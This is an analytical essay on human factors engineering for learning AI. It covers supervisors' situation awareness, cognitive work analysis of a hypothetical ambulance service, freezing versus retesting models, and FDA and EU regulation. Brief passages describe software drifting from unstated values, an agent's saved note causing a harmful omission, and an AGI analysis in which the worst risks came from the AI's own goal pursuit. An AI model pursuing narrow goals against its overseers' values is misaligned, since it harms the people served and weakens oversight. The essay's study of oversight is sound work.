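Short's own experiments are relevant to updates that make a system worse. In two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, people used forecasts that were 70% or 90% reliable to decide whether to close a school because of snow. Some also saw the raw data. There was a trend for the data to help most at the lower reliability. Gegoff and colleagues (2024), whom Short cites, similarly found that, for advice on uninhabited vehicles, more transparency improved accuracy when the advice was 65% reliable but not when it was 90% reliable. If this holds more widely, a transparent display would be most useful after an update that made a system less reliable.

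All this research compares more informative displays with less informative ones. Researchers would have to compare a changing system with a stable one to find out whether a display helps people follow a system that learns, and the National Academies committee listed work on that difference as a research need. They would also have to measure performance as well as awareness, because the two are only moderately linked. The evidence so far suggests that well-chosen information often helps people supervise automation that stays the same, but the claim that it also helps with automation that learns rests mostly on argument.

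### Does the argument need AI to be unintelligent?

The irony that AI is not very intelligent has held up least well. In 2023 Endsley described ChatGPT as able only to rephrase the information in its database and predict likely words. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's 2024 interview *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley still held that AI has no common sense and only recognises statistical patterns. As of late 2026, AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove and carry out software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, so rephrasing a database is no longer a good description of what they do.

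The other four ironies do not depend on this one. They assume only that the system still makes some errors and that a person is expected to catch them. Each describes a problem that grows as AI becomes more capable or more fluent, so recent progress should make all four more pressing.

The remedies depend on it more. Endsley infers from AI's limits that it will not take over functions completely, so design should centre on people's decisions. Whether a supervisor improves the results depends on how often the system is wrong. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the supervisor corrects, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that the supervisor wrongly overrides. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the supervisor helps only when:

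*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

This is the same as *e* > *f*/(*c* + *f*). A supervisor who corrects half the errors and spoils 0.5% of the correct decisions is useful if the system errs more than about 1% of the time. If the system is so opaque and changes so constantly that the supervisor corrects only 10% of its errors, that threshold rises to about 5%. The ironies therefore weaken the case for human supervision unless transparency or training can raise *c*.

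The two kinds of mistake are rarely equally bad, though. If a missed collision is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary change of course, the supervisor who corrects half the errors is worth having even when the system errs only once in 2,000 decisions. A ferry company could therefore have good reason to keep an officer watching a very capable navigation system, while an office that uses AI to sort routine letters might do better to check a sample afterwards.

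## The view that the whole work system must be the unit of study

Endsley's display connects one officer with one navigator. The ferry's operation also involves its engine room, a harbour controller, nearby ships and a head office that decides when to install updates. Neelam Naikar, an Australian defence researcher, and colleagues argue in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* that designers should study all of these together. The unit of study is then the sociotechnical system, which includes the people, their technology, their organisation and their surroundings.

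### From complex work to brittle designs

The argument starts with the complexity of work such as fighting a wildfire or running a military operation, where several teams in different places depend on each other and on many pieces of technology. The teams have incomplete information, and their goals shift as events unfold. The variables can affect one another, which makes cause and effect hard to trace, and nobody can list in advance everything that might happen.

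Standard design methods leave out most of the work system. Fitts's list compares people and machines in general, and levels of automation describe how one person and one machine share one narrow task. Both treat abilities as fixed, although the better performer can change from minute to minute. A driver facing a blocked road can, for the moment, plan a better route than software that can search the whole map in a second.

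AI makes this harder because it can do more and more of what people do but fails in different ways. Go and chess grandmasters have sometimes been unable to tell in time whether a computer's move was ingenious or a mistake. A supervisor who cannot tell good proposals from bad ones cannot sensibly approve or veto them, as the middle levels of automation require. But the machine also makes errors that rule out letting it act alone, as it would at the highest levels.

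Naikar and colleagues conclude that designing one task at a time produces brittle systems, which work well in the conditions their designers planned for but badly once people have to drop, delay or invent tasks. They want people and machines to work together on the same problems and swap tasks as the situation requires.

They support this with a 2018 study by Emilie Roth and colleagues of software for scheduling military transport. The options the software generated were usually obsolete because circumstances, such as the commander's priorities, had changed. When planners could adjust the settings behind the options and add options of their own, they considered a wider range than they might have thought of alone.

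The description of complex work is convincing, but the conclusion about brittle designs is less well supported. The paper cites no case in which designers built the same AI system by both approaches and compared how each coped with a surprise. The argument also depends on people always knowing, seeing or hearing something that the machine cannot. That is reasonable for a driver looking at a blocked road, but less so for office work, where software may have access to all the same documents and messages as the staff.

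### Three accounts of work as a system

Naikar and colleagues draw on three older ideas. One is distributed cognition, which Edwin Hutchins set out in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) after studying navigation aboard the US Navy ship *Palau*. The job took ten people and their instruments, and no single person determined the ship's progress. When the gyrocompass failed, the crew's division of work changed considerably. Hutchins concluded that the thinking took place across the group and its tools. If so, a test of one navigator's situation awareness would miss much of how the ship found its way.

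Erik Hollnagel and David Woods go further and treat a person and a machine working together as a single entity, a joint cognitive system. They ask whether this system achieves its goals and stays in control, and are less concerned with how its parts communicate. They define a cognitive system as one that "can modify its behaviour on the basis of experience" to reach its ends. A machine that learns in use seems to meet this definition even without a person, unlike the automatic controllers in Bainbridge's plants.

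Self-organisation, the idea that Naikar has done most to develop, explains how a group can coordinate without anyone directing it. In Bigley and Roberts's 2001 study of emergency crews, most of the firefighters asked reported breaking standard procedures to further the service's overall goals. On US aircraft carriers, Rochlin and colleagues saw a rigid hierarchy change into flat, informal arrangements when conditions required it, without any plan for the change. People in these settings rely less on formal rules and more on the basic limits of the work, such as the resources they have and the values they share. They improvise within those limits, and a new division of work emerges.

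Unlike adaptive automation, in which a designer decides beforehand what will trigger each shift of tasks, a self-organising system has no preset rule for these shifts.

All three ideas come from descriptions of how people work, and such descriptions are hard to turn into designs. Hutchins's step-by-step record of one position fix did not match the work done on the day the gyrocompass failed. Such records also describe work with existing equipment, so designs based on them can preserve bad habits or miss what new equipment would make possible. The new equipment will also change the work the records describe, which is Woods and Dekker's "envisioned world" problem.

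### Cognitive work analysis in an ambulance service

Naikar and colleagues therefore turn to cognitive work analysis, which Rasmussen and two colleagues set out in 1994 and Kim Vicente developed in 1999. It maps the limits that work must stay within, rather than recording or prescribing its steps.

Their example is a hypothetical ambulance service that uses AI. Two calls come in, one about a fractured leg and one about a heart attack. The software assigns the nearest first-aid crew to the leg and the nearest crew that can perform resuscitation to the heart attack. That may be good enough on a busy day, but on a quieter one a dispatcher notices that the first-aid crew is closer to the heart attack and sends both crews there so that help starts sooner. Then a driver finds the road blocked. A dispatcher who has overheard a colleague mention the blockage suggests a detour, but the driver sees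 a way through a golf course, and the software plots a new route from there.

The paper does not take this example through the five stages of the method. An analyst who did so might proceed as follows.

Work domain analysis describes what the service is for and what it has to work with, without referring to any particular emergency or who does what. The description has five levels. The top level is the service's purpose, which is to get medical help to people quickly. The second is the values by which the service judges itself, such as response time and fair cover across districts. The third is general functions such as transport and treatment, the fourth is what each piece of equipment can do, and the fifth is the physical things themselves. The level above an item shows why it is there, and the level below shows how the service can achieve it. The bottom level should include any ground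 that an ambulance can cross, so the golf course belongs there even though it is in no route plan.

Activity analysis identifies what needs doing in recurring situations, such as a single casualty or a major incident. The analyst can write the activity as questions about the state of the work: What is going on? What are the options? Is the current plan working? The analysis does not specify whether a person or a machine answers them.

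Strategies analysis lists ways of doing each activity. To assign ambulances, the service could send the nearest one, send the nearest suitable one, send two, or compare every possible assignment. Dispatchers seldom have time to compare every assignment, but the analyst keeps this strategy on the list because software might make it practical.

Only the fourth stage, social organisation and cooperation analysis, considers who could do the work. Suppose the actors are a dispatcher, a driver and the software. Only the driver can drive. The dispatcher, the software or both can rank the emergencies, and the same three options exist for assigning ambulances. Any combination of the three actors can plan the route, which gives seven options. This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 63 possible arrangements. A fixed allocation picks one of them. If the software loses its traffic data and can no longer help plan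 the route, 27 arrangements remain, and a service designed to support many arrangements can switch to one of these.

Finally, actor competencies analysis identifies what each person or machine must be able to do. Rasmussen distinguished practised skills such as steering, familiar rules such as sending a resuscitation crew to a heart attack, and reasoning from knowledge when no rule applies. A chemical accident with hundreds of unfamiliar burns would require this kind of reasoning. The software must also be able to accept dispatchers' decisions to send special equipment to the burns victims, and plan the response to the remaining emergencies around them.

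### Why limits might outlast a change in the machine

Suppose the service had relied on a list of steps instead. The software proposes the nearest suitable ambulance, and the dispatcher checks that it is the nearest and confirms. Then an update trains the software to hold an ambulance back where it predicts more calls. A dispatcher who still follows the list will reject good proposals as errors and undo the improvement.

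A display designed from the work domain analysis would show how long each ambulance needs to reach the patient, what its crew can do and which districts it would leave without cover. The dispatcher could use these facts to judge the software's proposals both before and after the update, whatever rule produced them. This reduces the need for an accurate mental model of the software, which is the part of Endsley's approach that is hardest to maintain when the software learns.

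How long each stage of the analysis lasts depends on how much it has to do with the software.

| Stage | Question for the analyst | Would an update to the dispatch software change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Work domain | What is the service for, and what does it have to work with? | Rarely; the software is one piece of equipment among many |
| Activity | What needs doing? | Seldom, though someone may now have to check the software's forecasts |
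| Strategies | How could it be done? | Sometimes, if the update makes a new method practical |
| Social organisation and cooperation | Who could do it? | Yes, if the software gains or loses an ability |
| Actor competencies | What does each actor need to be able to do? | Yes, including what dispatchers need to know about the software |

The method therefore helps most with the problem of having to list functions before use, because it does not assign them that early. It helps less with experiments, since researchers running a trial of the ambulance display would still have to deal with software that changed halfway through.

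Experiments covered in a 2002 review by Vicente provide some evidence for displays of this kind. Workers performed better with displays that used some of these ideas than with conventional ones. A separate test is needed to show whether the advantage survives a change in the automation. Researchers could train one group on each kind of display, change the software without warning, and compare how far each group's performance falls.

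### General AI and the field's other methods

Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021), who work in this tradition, asked in *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems* how well HFE methods would suit artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Their example was Prometheus, a fictional system imagined by the physicist Max Tegmark. They sorted HFE methods into fifteen categories and considered what each could add to the design of such a system. They judged that all fifteen could contribute, but that certain methods would need extending. Because Prometheus does not exist, they could not test the methods on it.

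In 2023 ten HFE researchers, including Salmon and Hancock, separately answered three questions about AGI: what its main risks are, which HFE concepts matter for it, and how the discipline can help. They most often asked for HFE specialists to work with AI developers, be involved throughout a system's life, and publish where developers will read their work. Catherine Burns wanted HFE students to take courses in machine learning, and warned against waiting for developers to ask for help. Neville Stanton asked for continual monitoring of each change and the ability to reverse it if the risks got out of control.

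Five of the ten named cognitive work analysis as a method to use. Missy Cummings, who had written her doctoral thesis on its inadequacies, named no method and called for researchers trained equally in both AI and human-systems engineering.

They disagreed about how many of the existing methods would remain useful. Burns expected work analysis, function allocation and levels of automation to remain relevant. Gemma Read thought many traditional concepts could become redundant, because people might be unable to monitor a very capable AI directly and the AI might design its own interfaces. Hancock expected HFE to have little influence, because commercial development moves much faster than professional design standards.

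Scott McLean's criticism is the most relevant to learning automation. Most HFE methods produce a static picture of a system, and those that cover whole systems take a long time to apply. McLean wanted to combine them with computer simulations, such as agent-based models, in which many simulated actors follow their own rules and the analyst studies the result. An ambulance service could then run its dispatch software through thousands of simulated shifts and see how the division of work changed as the software learned. However, the simulated dispatchers would need realistic habits, so somebody would have to collect data on how real dispatchers work.

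The ten answers are a useful record of what specialists want from their field. Since most of the ten specialists develop or use these methods, their support is weak evidence that the methods work on AI.

### The labour of a full analysis

Analysing a whole ambulance service takes far more effort than analysing one dispatcher with one screen, and cognitive work analysis requires several passes over the service. The effort matters more when the software keeps changing, because a six-month analysis would span 13 fortnightly releases. By the end, the early stages of the analysis might still be accurate, but its account of who could do what might not be.

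Naikar and colleagues concede that the labour involved is an obstacle, and suggest reducing it by treating a whole team as one actor or by analysing the work in less detail. When Naikar's group designed teams for a military aircraft, they carried out an extensive analysis, but the final design seemed to depend more on their overall understanding of the work than on the details. They admit that they cannot be sure, because they may have gained that understanding by going through the details.

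Language models might do part of the job. Sujan, Slater and Crumpton (2025) explored this in *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, using ChatGPT and Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini. FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is another systems method that maps how ordinary variations in different activities can combine. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out whole analyses alone. Both showed weaknesses, although ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive and followed the instructions more closely. Current models are much more capable and would probably do better. But a model that has only the service's manuals will have no information about dispatchers overhearing each other, and someone has to spend time in the control room to find that out.

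### From imagined systems to real ones

Critics can fairly complain that the leading examples are imaginary, since the ambulance service is hypothetical and Prometheus is fictional. Salmon, King and colleagues (2024), in *A framework of human factors methods*, matched HFE methods to each phase of a defence system's life, but left applying the framework to future research. *The Moral Compass as a Design Constraint* proposes displays that would show how close an AGI was to the edge of safe operation, but users do not yet have an AGI.

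Naikar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated cognitive work analysis on a self-organising system of people and AI. They reply that waiting for examples would defeat the purpose, because designers need a method that works before anyone can observe the new technology in use. People had little experience of working with modern AI in 2023. They also point to the method's record in conventional systems, where analysts have used parts of it to specify automation, including collaborative planning software, and to design teams for airborne command and control and for maritime surveillance aircraft.

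This is a good reason to try the method on AI, and a few researchers have begun to. *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (2025) applies cognitive work analysis to children's use of conversational agents that families already own. It examines both faults in the interface and how children adapt when a conversation breaks down, for example by solving the problem themselves, seeking help or persisting. These adaptations are part of the work system, and comparing what the child and the machine each do best would leave them out.

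Most other recent work offers frameworks. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) describes joint cognitive systems for cars that share the driving with a person and for large airliners with one human pilot and an AI co-pilot. In the airliners, tasks would shift between the pilot and the AI during a flight. *Augmented cognition requires a psychologically sound human role* adds a procedure and tools for designing such systems so that people take an active part instead of watching the AI or receiving its output.

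*Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (2026) repeats the complaint that traditional human factors assumes a person using a tool and a fixed division of functions. It treats people and AI as cognitively equal partners, yet gives people the leading role and the final decision. These commitments could conflict in a system that reorganises itself, because a person cannot make the final decision about a change of roles that nobody announced. The framework also borrows Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and applies them to both the person and the AI. CIEHF similarly aims to promote systems thinking in healthcare while relying on concepts such as workload. Researchers can study the whole work system and still use the established concepts, so the two views are closer in practice than they appear in argument.

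### When the machine moves the limits

The objection most specific to learning automation is that the machine may also change the limits. Work domain analysis describes relatively permanent properties of the environment. Some certainly are permanent, since a person whose heart has stopped needs help within minutes whichever version of the software is running, but others depend on how the service behaves.

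Suppose the dispatch software learns to reduce the average response time by keeping more ambulances in town. Of every 100 calls, 90 come from the town and ten from villages.

| | Town (90 calls) | Villages (10 calls) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 9 minutes | 15 minutes | 9.6 minutes |
| After learning | 7 minutes | 25 minutes | 8.8 minutes |

The average has improved, but villagers wait ten minutes longer. The analyst's list of values still includes fair cover across districts, but the service has stopped providing it, though nobody decided that it should. An agent that writes its own tools could also add means the analyst never listed, such as a way to send instructions straight to drivers.

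Self-organisation is especially vulnerable to this problem. Firefighters can depart from procedure safely because they share the goals it serves, but software that does so may be pursuing a narrower goal. *Its risk Jim but not as we know it*, by Baber, Stanton, Read and others, reports the same danger from a work domain analysis of an imagined combat aircraft run by an AGI. The most critical risks came from the AI's pursuit of its goals, not from poor performance.

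Naikar and colleagues accept that the method needs further work before it can adequately represent intelligent machines. But they want designs that can constrain a system even in states that nobody anticipated, and the analysis can help with this. Because it includes fair cover as a value, the service has a reason to track waiting times in each district and set a limit that the software may not exceed. The list of steps for confirming ambulances would have given nobody a reason to look at the villages. This approach protects only the values that somebody thought to write down, but it can work even if nobody knows how the software learned to neglect them.

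The service can also treat the software's developers as part of the system. Cognitive work analysis allows this, since its actors can include the people who designed the equipment. In *Human factors in the age of AI*, Vatn and Myklebust (2026) argue that learning makes it necessary. Designers of rule-based systems could test with users and improve the design until it was clearly ready. Retraining on new data removes that end point, so development and use become inseparable, and AI specialists have to keep working with users for as long as the system is in service. Vatn and Myklebust also add regulation to an older framework of people, technology and organisation, because rules such as the EU's AI Act affect how organisations develop and use these systems.

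In the ambulance service, a dispatcher who notices the longer waits in the villages needs a way to report them, before the next release, to the people who can retrain the software. This takes staff time on both sides, and a service that buys its software from an outside company will have to write the reporting arrangement into the contract.

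## The view that the system should be held still or tested again after each change

Endsley and Naikar both expect the machine to keep changing and try to help people cope. Other specialists keep the field's concepts as they are and either stop the machine from changing or test it again after each change. An ambulance service, for instance, could keep one approved version of its dispatch software for a year, or it could accept every new version but first test it with dispatchers in a simulator.

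### Hancock's call for limits

Peter Hancock, a psychologist at the University of Central Florida, has made the broadest case for restriction. *Imposing Limits On Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes the growing number of automated systems that work with less and less human control, and calls on designers to build in constraints that favour people. It asks practitioners to put users' interests above the technical and financial motives behind these systems, though Hancock was not hopeful that society would listen. Brill, Bliss and colleagues record Hancock making the same case to a panel on the ethics and legal liability of HFE professionals who help develop such systems.

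Hancock returned to the subject in "Avoiding Adverse Autonomous Agent Actions", which the journal *Human-Computer Interaction* published with replies. Kieslich (2021), in *Societal Reactions to Hopes and Threats of Autonomous Agent Actions*, summarises Hancock as arguing that machines will soon become truly independent agents, and that people should prepare because these agents will bring great benefits but also threaten humanity's existence. Salmon, in *controlling the demon*, wrote of an "urgent need for controls". Kieslich was more concerned with public opinion, which can exaggerate the benefits and dangers of a technology and so affect which systems society accepts.

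*The Intentions of Washing Machines*, by Harper, was the sharpest reply. Harper read Hancock as mainly claiming that a machine that learns will eventually become self-aware, and objected that no human factors research shows this. For Harper, self-awareness involves knowing one's intentions and being able to disown them, so a self-aware washing machine could refuse to do the washing. Harper also argued that modern AI works well because each system is limited to a particular task. That argument is weaker now that a single general-purpose model can write software, translate a contract and plan a journey.

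Harper is right that learning doesn't imply self-awareness, but the case for limits doesn't depend on self-awareness. The dispatch software that learned to leave villages waiting could do harm without having intentions. A cap on waiting times would have helped whether or not the software was aware of anything.

### The cliff-edge principle

Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, propose a more specific limit. Manufacturers usually automate each part of a task as soon as they can. A car, for example, gains automatic speed control, then steering, then the ability to drive itself on some roads, and the driver has less to do at each step. Young and Stanton would keep the driver in control until a machine can do the whole task with perfect reliability and without a human fallback, then hand everything over at once. They call this the cliff-edge principle because human involvement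 stays level and then drops to nothing.

Their argument builds on Don Norman's 1990 point that automation causes trouble when its intelligence is intermediate, so that it can handle many situations but not all of them. That leaves people with the supervising job that Bainbridge described. The European Union Agency for Railways (2022) similarly argues that partial automation often makes easy tasks easier and hard ones harder.

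Young and Stanton do allow automation of some parts of a task. Traction control in a car needs no conscious thought from the driver, and some fast jets are impossible to fly without a computer. In these cases the machine takes over an entire small job that people do without thinking or cannot do at all.

One objection to waiting is that people would die in crashes that automation could have prevented. Young and Stanton cite models by Kalra and Groves in which automated vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They doubt that such figures fully account for the problems people have with automation, but their main answer is that the same technology can help drivers without replacing them. Rear-end crashes made up over a quarter of road collisions, which was one argument for adaptive cruise control, a system that keeps a set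 distance from the car ahead. The same sensors could instead tell the driver how fast the gap is closing. Better brake lights might also help, without any automation.

This answer works only if such aids would save about as many lives as the automation, and Young and Stanton give no figures to show this. They also mention a warning that drivers may cancel out the benefit of better vision by changing how they drive.

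The principle is also worded more broadly than Young and Stanton seem to mean it. They write that anything between human and automatic control "only causes problems", yet a warning about the gap ahead is itself partial automation on the four-stage model, because the machine gathers and analyses the information. Their objection is to machines that take over most of the deciding and acting. Even for these machines, the evidence that people cope badly is fair for novices and thin for experienced crews.

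Young and Stanton expected full automation of driving to take several decades. Waymo already carries passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, though only within areas it has chosen and with remote staff to advise cars that get stuck. Its passengers have nothing to supervise, which satisfies the principle, but Waymo achieved this by restricting where its cars go rather than waiting for a car that can drive anywhere.

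Learning makes it harder to know when a machine has reached the edge. No test can prove perfect reliability. If a system runs for *n* hours without a dangerous failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 hours therefore takes 300,000 hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, collects 140,000 hours in a fortnight. If the developer retrains the model every fortnight and the old hours no longer count, no version will accumulate enough hours. Applying the cliff-edge principle requires either keeping the model unchanged for long enough or a good argument that evidence from the old version applies to the new one.

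### The price of a frozen model

Freezing a model until a regulator approves another version lets users and regulators have accurate information about which data went into the model and how it uses them. It also gives staff time to learn how the model behaves.

Boris Babic and colleagues discussed the drawback of freezing medical algorithms in a 2019 article in *Science* on how to regulate them. A model that keeps learning from new patients may make better decisions than a frozen one, which in urgent care can save lives. A regulator that insists on freezing the model may deny patients that improvement, but if it allows continuous learning, the system it approved may be a different one by the following month. They wanted regulators to concentrate on monitoring risks continuously instead of relying on a single decision about a locked product.

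The loss depends on how long the freeze lasts. A hypothetical alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would catch two more cases in every 100 for each month it kept learning. The hospital lets a copy learn in the background and installs it every three months. Compared with the copy, the version in use misses no extra cases per 100 in the first month, two in the second and four in the third, an average of two. If testing takes another month, the figures become two, four and six, an average of four.

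But this assumes that learning always helps. A batch of wrongly labelled records could make the alarm worse, and a system that learns in use would apply the worse alarm to patients before anyone had tested it. If that happened one month in six and the loss in the bad month was 30 cases per 100, the average loss would be five per 100, and the hospital would do better with the slow schedule. Hospitals rarely know either number in advance, so they have reason to measure both before choosing.

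Freezing the system also preserves its faults. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, by the engineer Missy Cummings, describes how a small piece of tape on a speed limit sign caused a Tesla to go 85 miles per hour instead of 35. Cummings calls this kind of weakness passive vulnerability, because the attacker alters the surroundings without touching the software. Once such a trick is public, cars remain exposed to it while the manufacturer waits for approval of a corrected model.

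### When to test again

Cummings would let systems change but test them routinely after they enter service, including with people. A "meaningful" change to the software or a change in the conditions of use should trigger these tests.

The second trigger applies even to a frozen model, because of concept drift, a change over time in the relationship between a model's inputs and the right answers. If a hospital starts giving many of its patients a drug that slows the heart, a normal pulse may no longer mean that a patient is well. The alarm receives the same kind of numbers and follows the same rule as before, but the rule is now wrong. Cummings considers detecting and measuring drift an open problem.

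Testing starts with requirements, which state what a system must do. Cummings lists 14 matters to settle at this stage, such as where the AI is brittle, what new tasks this will create for people, and whether people could help detect an attack without being overloaded. Cummings says engineers should also require auditability, meaning that someone can examine the data and models for bias and drift. A new AI maintenance workforce would do this work, looking after the data, checking the models and helping testers trace the effects of any problem. One study that Cummings cites found that an average of 3.4% of the items in ten major datasets were mislabeled, and retraining on such data can introduce new errors into a system that used to work.

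This is a research programme, and Cummings reports no trial of it. "Meaningful" is the hardest term to define. The amount of changed code is a poor guide, since small software changes can have unexpected effects. Overall accuracy is not a much better guide. For example, the old and new versions of a scan reader could each make 50 errors in 1,000 scans but share only ten of those errors. Both would be 95% accurate, yet the new version would get 40 scans wrong that the old one got right, and staff have learned to trust the system on those scans.

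A hospital could count such reversals on a fixed set of scans and test with staff whenever the count passes a limit. That would catch changes in where the software makes mistakes, but not every change that matters to people. When the ferry's navigator became better at handling traffic, for example, its silence came to mean something different to the officer. A change matters to a supervisor if it makes an established habit wrong, so somebody has to know what those habits are.

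### Testing people and AI together

Endsley avoids the problem of definition by proposing tests with users before every deployment. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* calls this a lifecycle approach. The tests should show whether, in realistic conditions, people understand the system, notice when it goes wrong and can put things right. They should measure situation awareness and trust as well as usability, and check for unintended effects, such as people behaving differently because the AI is there.

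If a new version came out every fortnight and 20 clinicians each spent four hours testing it, the tests would take 26 × 20 × 4 = 2,080 hours a year, or about one full-time job. A large manufacturer could pay for that, but a small hospital could not repeat the tests for every product it uses.

Getting a clear answer from so few people is harder. Suppose staff catch 80% of the old version's errors, and the hospital wants to know if this falls to 70% with the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual significance threshold, the test needs about 290 decisions per version on scans that the software got wrong. Twenty clinicians could provide these by judging 15 such scans each. But if the software errs on only 5% of scans, each clinician would have to read 300 scans to see 15 errors. The testers can save time by adding errors, but then the clinicians will learn to expect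 them and watch more closely than they would at work. Decisions by the same clinician also tend to resemble each other, so the test would need more than 290 per version.

Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* presents joint activity testing as a way to find brittleness, meaning a collapse in performance when the work gets harder. The method measures the person and the machine together on cases of varying difficulty, whereas most tests examine them separately.

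Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods, who developed this method, used it in a study published in 2025. They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assess ten past patient cases for signs of an approaching emergency. The participants used three forms of AI support, which combined recommendations and explanations in different ways. The researchers chose cases on which the AI ranged from very accurate to badly misleading. With all three forms, people did better than they did without AI when the AI was most accurate, and worse when it was most misleading. Morey, Rayo and Woods propose that tests of AI in safety-critical work should, at a minimum, measure people and AI together and include cases on which the AI does well, moderately and badly.

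Their results show why testing the algorithm alone is not enough, and why explanations are not a reliable safeguard. But the study used only ten cases, so it cannot show how often the AI would mislead nurses on a real ward. It also tested a fixed algorithm. After an update, the AI may do well on cases it used to get wrong and badly on others. If the testers keep the old cases, they may miss the new weaknesses, but if they choose new cases, they can't compare the two versions directly. Using both sets solves this but makes the test longer.

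The National Academies committee described another method, developed by Gorman and colleagues, that records how the people and machines in a simulated system affect one another before, during and after a disturbance. The committee found such work promising but said it needed more research to validate it. Jan Maarten Schraagen, writing about military AI in the 2023 special issue of Ergonomics, likewise concluded that the field needs new methods of testing and evaluation. A rule requiring tests with people after each change would therefore come before there is agreement on how to run them.

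### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers obtain approval for changes in advance. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and install them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a plan might allow a company to retrain its scan-reading software on images from new scanners, as long as the software still detects 90% of tumours in a fixed set of test scans. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. Changes may be automatic, so the scheme can cover some learning while a device is in use.

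Under the guidance, manufacturers should explain how they will inform users about updates. The guidance does not require a new user test for every update, though a manufacturer can include one in its plan.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk. A provider must have such a system assessed again after a "substantial modification". If the system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. These rules were due to apply in stages from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

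The Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its abilities and limits and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. An update can undermine both. Yet no provision expressly requires the provider to check after each change that overseers still understand the system.

European aviation guidance is stricter about learning. EASA's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that are frozen at approval and excludes systems that learn in operation. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more formal specifications. A new version of an approved model counts as a design change, and the applicant has to show that the aircraft or equipment still meets the requirements. Whether this involves new trials with pilots depends on how the change affects their work.

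The American and European schemes for planned changes are a sensible compromise between freezing and unlimited learning, but their criteria mainly concern a change's effect on the machine. The scan reader that swapped 40 old errors for 40 new ones could still meet a plan's minimum accuracy, even though the staff's habits would now be wrong. Regulators could close much of this gap by requiring manufacturers to state in each plan which changes they count as meaningful enough to trigger a test with users.

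### Agents that keep notes

Planning ahead also assumes that the manufacturer makes the changes, or at least knows what kind they will be. An agent with a memory can change without the manufacturer doing anything or knowing what kind of change to expect. Suppose a hospital agent drafts letters to family doctors when patients go home, and a consultant tells it to leave out normal test results. The agent saves a note to do so, and a month later it omits a normal result that a family doctor needed to rule out a disease.

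The rules may not cover this, since the approved model has not changed. The AI Act refers to systems that "continue to learn" without defining the phrase, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether saving a note counts as learning.

The hospital could extend the freeze by turning the memory off or clearing it after each session. The consultant would then have to repeat every instruction, including useful ones such as a patient's preferred language. The hospital could not feasibly test every possible memory, since even ten notes, each present or absent, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

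The hospital might do better with a narrower limit that lets the agent save facts about patients but not rules about what to leave out, which checks to skip or which tools to use. Software can enforce part of this by storing permissions where the agent cannot edit them. Separating facts from rules is harder in ordinary language, because a fact such as "Dr Shah never reads normal results" also works as a rule.

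The hospital can also test the agent's existing memories. Each month it could copy the stored notes from 20 wards, run the agent with each copy on the same 50 test cases and compare the letters. If 19 of the letters for a case mention an important normal result and one leaves it out, somebody can look for the note responsible. The agent could have been using that note for up to a month before the test found the problem, so the hospital would still need doctors who notice when something is missing from a letter.

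## The view that the discipline is fading and should turn to data

Endsley, Naikar and Cummings recommend different methods, but all expect HFE specialists to have a say in how people work with learning automation. De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, doubt that developers will listen. They argue that the field's research is losing credibility, and think it plausible that larger disciplines such as computer science will absorb the field.

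Both work in a robotics department at Delft University of Technology, and they want HFE to move closer to engineering. In a critique that came out two months later, Hollnagel and Dekker complain that the field already treats people too much like machines.

The idea of a fading discipline comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1978 that some disciplines wither because scientists lose interest in theories with little substance that no one has refuted. De Winter and Eisma apply this to HFE's research but not to its practitioners. They accept that interviews, usability studies and the older guidelines on colour and lighting have proved useful.

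### Five charges

They make five charges against the research:

1. Its main terms are inconsistent and predict little. Their chief examples are workload and situation awareness, whose measures do predict performance only weakly.
2. Studies of automation have almost no effect on products. Researchers have warned for decades that people make poor supervisors of machines, and Tesla still released a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel.
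3. Researchers design experiments to finish projects on time. Supervisors want at least four journal articles from each doctoral student in about four years, so they choose studies that are sure to work, such as an hour in a simulator with student volunteers.
4. Few researchers share data or code, so others cannot build on their results.
5. Other disciplines and large technology companies are taking over the subject, often without using HFE's terms or knowing its history.

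De Winter and Eisma's best example of a convenient experiment is the take-over study. In hundreds of simulator experiments, an automated car prompts the driver to take control, typically within five to seven seconds. Almost no such cars exist, and they discount the one Mercedes-Benz sells because it drives itself only in traffic jams on selected roads. In the partly automated cars people do own, the driver may have about one second, and often has to act before the system detects any problem. Researchers had hardly studied these "silent" take-overs.

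This gap matters for automation that learns. Drivers can respond to a warning whichever version of the software is running, but without one they have to know where the system tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge out of date.

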